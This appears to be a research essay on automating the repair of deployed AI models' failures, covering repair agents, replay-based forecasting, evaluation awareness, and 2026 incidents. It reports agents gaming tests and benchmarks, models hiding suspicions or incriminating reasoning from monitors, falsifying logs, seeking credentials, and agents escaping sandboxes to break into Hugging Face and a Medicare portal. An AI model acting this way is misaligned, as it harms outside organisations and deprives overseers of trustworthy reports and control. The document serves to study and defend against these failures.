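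Resubmitting a model can change its ranking. If random variation in the score has a standard deviation of three points, the best of 20 identical submissions will beat the model's true score by nearly six points on average. One resubmitted method reached the top three on its leaderboard, although none of the 39 became a reported result.

The 2.4% includes only the cases the monitor caught. The monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and relied partly on the agents stating their intentions in their reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases but warns that this might not be true of future models. In the weak-to-strong study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the teacher altogether.

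Both studies kept the test answers from the agents, although Anthropic says it has since learned that Claude can extract test labels from a remote scoring service. In a loop fed by real usage, an agent might write the test itself, because none exists yet for a newly discovered failure. It could then make the test easier without breaking any rule against stealing answers.

### Repairs that start from error logs

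Pioneer Agent, the system described by Atreja and colleagues, comes closest to starting from usage, since it works from the marked errors in a deployed model's logs. It has to work out which errors training could fix, because some come from wrong labels or a badly formatted prompt. It then assembles a training set from three kinds of material:

- corrected examples, which make up 40% to 60%
- "hard negatives", cases that resemble an error but need a different answer, which make up 25% to 35%
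- examples from the model's previous training, which make up 10% to 20% and help it keep what it already knows.

The hard negatives serve the same purpose as A3's harmless queries. If a model that sorts customer messages mistakes refund requests for complaints, its new training data needs to include real complaints about refunds as well as refund requests. Otherwise, the model may start labeling every complaint as a refund request.

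In its two production-style trials, the agent raised accuracy at recognising what a user wanted from 84.9% to 99.3%, and the F1 score for picking out names and similar details from 0.345 to 0.810.

The limit of two newly wrong answers per update is a count, so its strictness depends on how many old answers the agent checks. If it checked 200, a model that got 1% of previously correct answers wrong would pass about two-thirds of the time. The limit also resets at each update, so small losses could build up, as losses of general ability can.

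Chat assistants are harder to repair this way because a request for a 100-page edit can have many acceptable replies, while a customer message has a correct category. Like *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, the study did not test its fixes in a real release.

### From a description to a test

To reproduce a failure, a repair agent would need to know what the user wrote, what came earlier in the conversation, which tools the model had and what its standing instructions were. A cluster's name, description and size are not enough. Chen and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They propose a tool that would turn a few examples of such a failure into a realistic test. The tool does not exist yet in their account, and it would also need transcripts to work from.

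Some of their results suggest that a written description of a failure might be enough for an agent to fix it. Each Petri audit starts from such a description, a scale for scoring the worst behaviour, and instructions to invent a new situation that provokes the failure. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, the agent improved the model using only these audits. However, the descriptions covered familiar failures that existing benchmarks had already defined. A cluster description written by a model summarising thousands of conversations would be much less precise.

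An agent could start by turning the description into a rule that a judge can apply, such as "the assistant promises work after its reply ends, and no available feature can do it". The second half of the rule excludes promises the assistant can keep. The agent would then write requests that might trigger the failure and run them on the current model. It could use counts from the usage data to fill in some details that the description leaves out. For example, if most of the real failures involved long documents, the agent could make most of its test documents long.

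A test made of realistic requests may produce too few failures to show whether a repair worked. Suppose the assistant makes false promises in 110 of every 100,000 responses. A test of 200 typical requests would probably contain no failures, even before the repair. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair had halved the rate, the agent would need about 43,000 typical requests for each version of the model. If it instead wrote requests that caused the failure 21% of the time, it would need fewer than 200 for each version.

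Repair agents have a strong reason to exaggerate the conditions that cause a failure. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, which left room for improvement. Their harness also had to evaluate a method in about 30 minutes, which would be hard to do with tens of thousands of long conversations. But each change that makes the failure more common also makes the test less like ordinary use.

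Optimising against a single test is risky even when it measures the right failure. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues let agents optimise against one prompt-injection benchmark instead of several. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents hadn't used, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, which means the repaired model did worse than the original on the second. A larger experiment with jailbreaks produced almost no average improvement on unseen benchmarks, whichever of three benchmarks the agents optimised against.

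The jailbreak experiment also showed that a reconstructed test needs harmless requests, because otherwise a method can score well by making the model refuse too much. On one benchmark, methods that did this closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed a check on harmless requests. Similarly, a model could get a perfect score on a test of false promises by never promising anything.

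An agent should therefore write several tests from the same description, each based on a different idea of what triggers the failure. It could train on some and keep the others for checking, as A3 does with its hypotheses. The gap between A3's own results and the outside sycophancy benchmark suggests that holding out tests isn't enough when one system writes both the training data and the tests. Having a different model write the held-out tests would help, since the repaired model might otherwise pass them by learning the habits of the model that wrote its training data.

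People can also check a reconstructed test with little effort. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 responses to see whether the labels were right and whether the model was showing the failure rather than misunderstanding the question. Someone who did this for a false-promise test might notice that half of the requests explicitly asked the assistant to pretend to be a human editor. A model that did so wouldn't be making the mistake that real users had encountered.

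### When the test reproduces the wrong cause

A reconstructed test can produce the reported behaviour for a reason that has little to do with real users. Suppose the new standing instructions cause most of the false promises in the invented April investigation. The cluster description mentions long documents and late delivery but not the instructions, so the agent leaves them out of its test. The model then rarely fails, so to get a usable failure rate, the agent adds urgent deadlines and pleading users until the model starts making promises to placate them.

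Suppose this sort of pressure causes 30% of the false promises in real use and the instructions cause the other 70%. If the agent trains the model to make 90% fewer false promises under pressure, but the training doesn't affect those caused by the instructions, the agent's test will show a 90% improvement. False promises in real use will fall by only 27%, from 110 per 100,000 responses to about 80.

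The training might help with both causes. If it taught the model that it can't work after a reply ends, the model might stop making such promises whatever prompted them. But Chen and colleagues warn that a repair for one mechanism may not work for another. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate problems, even though both are deception. An agent that skipped reconstruction and used the nearest existing benchmark would face the same risk. The deception benchmarks test whether a model states what it knows to be false, so they might not help with an assistant that wrongly believes it can work in the background.

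An agent can use usage data to catch some wrong reconstructions without seeing any conversations. If false promises are 200 times as common with long documents as with other requests, a test in which the model fails equally often with both has probably missed something. Similarly, if the failure became more common in April, the test should produce more failures with April's model and instructions than with March's. The agent could also remove the suspected cause and see whether the failures stop.

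These checks can rule out a bad explanation more easily than confirm a good one. Long documents often come with deadlines, so a test based on deadlines might show the same pattern as one based on length. An agent would have to vary the two separately, by writing requests for long documents with no deadline and for short ones due in an hour. It could then query the usage data to see which combination had the higher rate, although each query would use some of the privacy budget.

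Agents may solve the wrong problem without noticing, and their reviewers may not notice either. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact. Each produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled sets of proposed code changes, and researchers who looked through them often came away with mistaken impressions. The metrics also frequently failed to capture the spirit of the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that optimisation will probably make the problem worse, because it leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. One such mistake would be a reconstructed test that looks like the cluster description but has a different cause.

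Starting from real examples would avoid much of the guesswork. OpenAI's judges already read full conversations from users whose settings allow it. A developer could run a repair agent like A3 inside the same protected system, where it could see the standing instructions and earlier messages, and release only the finished test. This would be less private than working from descriptions. A3 creates new queries by varying the original, so details of a user's manuscript or illness could survive in the new queries. The developer would need to check them before using them elsewhere.

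This approach would still leave out users who had not given permission, including many businesses. For their failures, the agent would have to rely on descriptions unless the customer agreed to share an example. A developer could build the test from permitted conversations and compare its pattern of failures with the counts from everyone else. If the patterns differed, the agent would have a reason to look for another cause before training anything.

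## Can a fix be checked against real usage before release?

A repaired model can do well on tests its repair agent wrote and still fail often elsewhere, as A3's sycophancy results showed. Real conversations are a fairer test because nobody wrote them to suit a theory about the cause of the failure. Deployment simulation uses them by having a new model continue the openings of past conversations. OpenAI has mainly used this method to forecast how new models will behave, but a repaired model is also a new model, so OpenAI's results suggest how far a developer could trust the method to check a fix.

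### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to each message and discard what followed.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
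4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the AI judge's instructions for each one, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on live conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The test covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The judge, GPT-5, checked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or vulnerable users, including hate speech and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine concerned the model's own conduct, such as telling users it was working in the background when it wasn't.

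The table shows six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, which came from replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. All figures are per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Lies about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricates facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
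| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Uses web search as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts would have been useful. The replay predicted about half of the fall in false claims of background work and a tripling of lies about tools. But the last three forecasts implied improvements over GPT-5.2's live rates, and all three behaviours became more common. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 to fabricate fewer facts, the replay would have suggested that the training had halved fabrication when it had actually increased by a fifth.

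Even an accurate forecast doesn't show that the rate is right, because the same judge produces both numbers and will probably make the same mistakes in each. OpenAI has said that its judge for fabricated facts is less precise than it would like, meaning that too many of its flags are wrong.

### Did the forecasts beat simpler methods?

OpenAI's usual safety tests include "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the replay on categories of harmful content. In 13 cases, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

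The gap is partly due to extremism, which accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six misses. The prompts produced no failures from any of the models in that category, so they could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the replay would be right in nine of the remaining ten and the prompts in seven. If smaller changes are included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. The replay's lead is based on a small number of cases, most of them from releases that Williams and colleagues analysed in retrospect.

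A harder test compares the replay with the simple assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues preregistered this comparison for GPT-5.4, committing to their hypotheses and scoring method in advance. The replay's estimate was closer to the live rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the result did not support their hypothesis.

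Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so assuming no change is a good guess. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was closer than that assumption in eight. But this comparison favors the replay, because assuming no change is bound to be off by at least a factor of 1.5 in those categories. A developer also doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so it can't choose the better method for each one.

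Williams and colleagues made some of the forecasts in this comparison after the model's release. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, improved their software after GPT-5.4 came out, and filed a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They then found two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, both of which had favoured the replay. In one, they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. After the corrections, the replay estimated rates better than challenging prompts did in six of nine categories, down from eight, and they no longer treat that result as confirmatory.

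OpenAI reports that its forecasts for three releases were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a failure is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000. A fix that cut the rate by a third would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary forecasting error. Replaying the same openings with the old and fixed models can reduce this problem, because some of the errors will affect both.

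### The failure that the replay found and then missed

The last row of the table shows calculator hacking, in which the model passes off arithmetic as a web search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues used that model to replay earlier conversations, their automated audit found the behaviour, so it would have alerted OpenAI before release. This is encouraging because the audit can find a failure that the original conversations don't contain. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it is the only new failure the researchers know of in the period they studied, so this one case is weak evidence of how many rarer failures the audit would catch.

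For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance can't explain the gap, because in a sample of 200,000 responses the predicted rate amounts to about three cases, whereas the live rate would have produced about 70.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference between the replay and live rates had to come from the artificial environment. They then compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolated the effect of changes in what users were asking. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

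Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies through different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. Engineers can improve the software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But a failure can also disappear in a replay for reasons unrelated to the model.

Before using a replay to check a fix, a developer should test whether the replay reproduces the failure in the model without the fix. If calculator hacking occurs in 35 of every 100,000 live responses but hardly ever in a replay with the same model, the replay can't show whether a fix worked.

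OpenAI ran a general check of this kind before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. The typical error was again a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be noise. The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, but this would be stronger evidence if the same replay had found the behaviour in a model known to have it. OpenAI had also changed its software too much to fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release.

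### How many responses does a check need?

Suppose a developer replays 100,000 conversations with a repaired model and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 3 per 100,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none, so the developer can rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. At 2.6 billion responses a day, a rate of 3 per 100,000 would mean 78,000 failures.

Showing that a repair reduced a failure takes more data than showing that the failure is rare. For rare failures, the number of responses needed from each model is approximately

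n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the repair. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 10 to 5 per 100,000, the formula gives about 470,000 responses from each model.

| Rate before repair, per 100,000 | Responses per model to detect a fall by half | Responses per model to detect a fall by nine-tenths |
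|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47,000 | 11,000 |
| 35.2 (calculator hacking in GPT-5.4) | 134,000 | 30,000 |
| 16 (false claims of background work in GPT-5.2) | 294,000 | 67,000 |
| 10 | 470,000 | 107,000 |
| 1.7 | 2.8 million | 630,000 |

With 200,000 conversations per model, a developer could probably tell if a fix had halved GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, but not if one had halved GPT-5.2's false claims of background work. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

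Finding an unknown failure also depends on whether the auditor notices it. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues calculated that their sample of about 700,000 live conversations would almost certainly contain at least ten cases of any failure more common than about 2.9 per 100,000. They found no new kind of misalignment, but to conclude that none existed above that rate, they had to assume that the auditor would notice any failure that appeared ten times.

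The formula also assumes one planned comparison. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, it tested many behaviours at a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of tests. At that level, about one in ten unchanged behaviours would appear to have changed. An agent that keeps the best of 20 repairs has the same problem, so it needs to confirm the chosen repair on fresh conversations.

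A developer can test a fix with much less computing by replaying more of the conversations in which the failure is likely. In the invented figures for March, false promises occurred in 1,500 of every 100,000 responses about long documents and 40 of every 100,000 overall. Detecting a fall by half would take about 118,000 responses from each model in a random sample, but only about 3,100 if every conversation concerned a long document. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling this way for rare failures, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. The developer would still need some ordinary conversations to check whether the fix had caused problems elsewhere.

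### Can a model recognise a replay?

A fix could appear to work only because the model detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness three ways in GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Live use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
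| The model's reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

By all three measures, the replay was much closer to live use than conventional tests were. GPT-5.2 often identified the conventional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. It also sometimes misclassified real use as a test, mostly when users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

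The third measure covers what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the task. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. For example, it might follow an instruction only because it thinks a monitor could catch it disobeying. OpenAI found that such reasoning increased while it trained its o3 model to be more capable, before any safety training.

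Safety training can make metagaming disappear from a model's reasoning without making it clear why. In one test, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between a late stage of its capability training and its release, the share of its answers with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing its suspicions down. OpenAI is still trying to distinguish between these explanations. A developer that checks a fix by reading the model's reasoning has the same difficulty.

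### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent session is harder to replay than a chat because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, websites and databases that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live versions could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge then saw the real and simulated versions of the agent's work and had to pick the real one. Without these resources, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. With all of them,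 it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

Later replays were less convincing. The simulation fooled the judge 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, so the newer judge did better than guessing. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the models and the judge had changed.

Some evidence supports the forecasts for agents. A replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would do seriously unwanted things, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model in real use by staff. But some of the replayed tasks came from staff using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this forecast was easier than one for a model that nobody had used yet.

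OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the closest published example of using a replay to check whether known failures have become less common. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned and 73 of Sol's, a 53% drop that is too large to be due to chance. Some behaviours were more common in Astra, including searching for credentials.

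Astra also mentioned the possibility of a test more often than Sol, in 9.6% of the tasks compared with 2.8%. The rate in the original work, by a mix of models, was 0.76%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This suggests that the improvement was not just a result of suspicions that the models wrote down. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitor relied on to identify misconduct. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to misconduct becoming harder to detect.

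Other tests suggest that much of it is real. In one that OpenAI built after it finished training Astra, agents ran into a barrier such as an access error. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%.

### What outside researchers can check

Outside researchers can't replay a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with live rates.

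WildChat is dated, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Even so, the replay reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the rate in live use. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

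An outsider could therefore roughly tell which failures are common, but would struggle to check most fixes. The errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours involving agents and tools as for the rest. One of the six was falsely promising to work in the background.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

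Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models by four developers, and compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. For the 11 models in both, the rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This may mean everyday failures predict more serious ones. But Sheahan and Carroll think it may also mean that Petri's overall score largely reflects everyday failures, in which case the agreement is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour.

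### Why a replay covers only past contexts

Even with a perfect environment, a replay tests a repair only in situations that users reached with an earlier model. Suppose the old model promised a manuscript by six o'clock and the user comes back to ask for it. The repaired model has to respond to a promise it might never have made. In live use, it might have told the user at the start that it couldn't work in the background, and the user might have asked for one chapter at a time. No past conversation shows how well the repaired model would handle that request.

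OpenAI replays only one response per conversation, so it doesn't see how users react to the change. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. It may help more when a fix is meant to change the course of a conversation.

What users ask also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although changes to the standing instructions may explain some of this. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations. When testing a fix, using the same conversation openings for the models before and after training also prevents a change in usage from being mistaken for an effect of the training.

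Recent conversations can't help when a release lets people do something new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work on a task for much longer than earlier ones. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

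OpenAI later described measuring alignment with replays, fixed tests for known failures, and AI auditors that search for new ones. It warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that a task is artificial, even when the task came from a real user. As models get better at spotting these inconsistencies, OpenAI expects it will need to keep improving the simulation and checking its forecasts against live use.

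Auditors can change the task and its surroundings, watch how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user. To test a fix for false promises, an auditor could give the model a scheduling tool that breaks halfway through a job, which may not have happened in any past conversation. But because auditors look for failures, their results can't show how often users will encounter them.

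## Where does delay remain between a failure and its repair?

Faster research shortens only part of the delay between a failure and its repair. Research agents can find a repair in hours, but users keep encountering the failure until the developer has noticed it, decided to act and released a new version.

### A delay budget

A delay budget lists how long each stage takes. In the invented example below, a chat assistant's failure pattern takes 30 days to go from first appearance to confirmed repair.

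| Stage | Days | What automation can shorten | What it can't shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough cases accumulate | 5 | The search, by covering more of the traffic | The wait for users to run into a rare failure |
| Analysis | 2 | Reading and grouping conversations | People's checks on the AI judges |
| Triage | 3 | Sorting reports and alerting staff | Deciding which failures matter most |
| Reproduction | 3 | Writing and running test requests | Getting permission to use real examples |
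| Repair | 7 | Trying many methods at once | Each training run on a large model |
| Regression testing | 3 | Running many tests at once | A single test that takes days |
| Approval | 2 | Preparing the evidence | A person's reading and judgement |
| Rollout | 2 | Releasing in steps and watching for errors | Time at each step for problems to show |
| Confirmation | 3 | Counting failures in live use | The wait for harms that appear late |

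The research stages, reproduction and repair, together take 10 days. If agents cut that to half a day, the total falls only from 30 days to 20.5, because the other stages still take 20. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

Half a day is also optimistic. Chen and colleagues let their agents work for up to two days on small models and a week on larger ones.

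Agents save more time when repairs fail often. Suppose half of all repairs fail regression testing, and the developer restarts the research after each failure. The average repair then needs two rounds of research and testing, so the total rises to 43 days with human researchers but only to 24 with agents.

But faster research can lengthen the wait at later stages. If reviewers can approve two repairs a week and agents start producing ten, the backlog grows by eight a week. After four weeks, a new repair would join a queue of 32 and wait 16 weeks. The developer could approve several repairs as one release, but if that release made something worse, it would be harder to tell which repair caused the problem.

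The time needed to accumulate cases varies most. If a cluster needs at least 25 cases, a failure that occurs in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses would form one after about 1.47 million responses. ChatGPT would produce that many in less than a minute at 2.6 billion responses a day, while a service with 100,000 responses a day would need 15 days. But a developer that analyses only 250,000 responses a week would need about six weeks, however busy its service is. It could shorten this stage by analysing more of the traffic, but would lose some of the privacy protection that small random samples provide.

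Few developers publish durations for the other stages, and the published durations vary widely. Anthropic's staff spend several weeks refining their questions for usage data, while Cursor can turn users' feedback into a new version of its coding model in as little as five hours.

### Three delays from 2026

Some of the best-documented delays come from incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing. These incidents show how long a developer can have evidence of a failure without acting on it, although the failures did not occur in customer conversations.

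| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agent enters a Medicare data portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July |

#### The Hugging Face break-in

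OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the fullest account of the first incident. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require exploiting software flaws. The agents should have had no internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Agents in earlier training runs had learned to leave each other notes there and to use it as a route to the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May.

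On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the system, closed the known holes and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt system came online. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test.

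OpenAI took a week from the end of the break-in at Hugging Face to connect it with its own models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff received a separate alert and responded by starting to shut down the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

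The more important delay came earlier, when triage failed. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the break-in, and its staff correctly identified the source. But they didn't treat the finding as a reason to stop, so better detection alone would not have helped.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. For the most severe alerts, if staff can't conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff now have to justify continuing rather than stopping. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate in hindsight. An outside review by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, can't settle what went wrong in June because, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents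 hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July.

#### The Medicare portal

In the second incident, on 18 June in the United States (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using emails and texts that the government later gave to parliament.

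OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past training and test runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there read the email almost 36 hours later. On 15 September, they confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline.

The agency closed the portal 88 days after the break-in, by Australian dates. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it emailed the agency, and five more before the portal closed. For the first 83 days, OpenAI had not warned the agency about the flaw, which someone else could have found and used.

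Automation could have shortened the first period, since the evidence was already in OpenAI's records. The second period depended mostly on people deciding whom to tell and how much they needed to know before doing so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, telling a parliamentary hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

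Triage can also stall when an incident fits no existing category. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki. OpenAI had agreed to reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harms, but this incident was not clearly either. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about it for weeks before the public did. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* reports that, under a process OpenAI introduced in September, any employee can flag a possible incident, and the company may disclose some cases before it has finished investigating.

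#### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic found its incidents quickly once it started looking. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company began reviewing old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. By the next day, it had found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It told its testing partner on 27 July, contacted the organisations, and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

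The models' exercises involved breaking into a fictional company's computers. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on.

That first review covered 141,006 runs but missed a fourth incident, which occurred in January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then used a simple filter to search about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

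Once Anthropic searched for incidents, it needed about a day to find them. They had gone unnoticed, in the longest case for three months or more, because it had not searched sooner. Both Anthropic's review and the one that uncovered the Medicare incident began because of the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that a developer should search its records on a schedule instead of waiting for an incident elsewhere to prompt it.

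Usage analytics would probably not have found these incidents any sooner. Anthropic's four incidents involved only seven runs, too few to pass a minimum cluster size of 25. There was also no user whose worsening mood could have signaled a problem. The developers' task was easier in one respect than it would be with customer conversations, because they could read the complete records without exposing a customer's private life.

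### Quick measures and retraining

A developer can protect users before a retrained model is ready. It can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o overly flattering. It can also change the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or add a classifier that blocks the unwanted behaviour.

An early partial fix can prevent about as many failures as a large speedup in research. Suppose the failure in the delay budget occurs 1,100 times a day. On day 10, after triage, the developer changes the system prompt, which halves the rate. The retrained model ends the failure when rollout finishes, on day 27 with human researchers or halfway through day 18 with agents.

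| Approach | Failures before rollout finishes |
|---|---|
| Retraining with human researchers | 29,700 |
| Prompt change, then retraining with human researchers | 20,350 |
| Retraining with agents | 19,250 |
| Prompt change, then retraining with agents | 15,125 |

Evidence from the 2026 incidents suggests that quick measures can be very effective. OpenAI built a test of how often its models attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the system prompt and surrounding software from its Codex product could reduce this rate to less than 1% of its previous level. The experiments added both together, so they don't show how much the prompt would achieve alone.

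Anthropic found that the classifiers it uses with Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents it first reported. But in a simulation of the most serious incident, two newer models still took severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement, but it did not train the newer models specifically to repair this failure, so the comparison doesn't show how well targeted retraining would work.

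Each quick measure also has gaps. Returning to an earlier version brings back the faults that the update had fixed. A new system prompt may not reach businesses that write their own. A classifier can block harmless requests, and it protects people only where it is switched on. OpenAI and Anthropic had both turned theirs off for these tests to measure what the models could do without them. Retraining changes the model itself, so the repair remains when someone removes the other protections.

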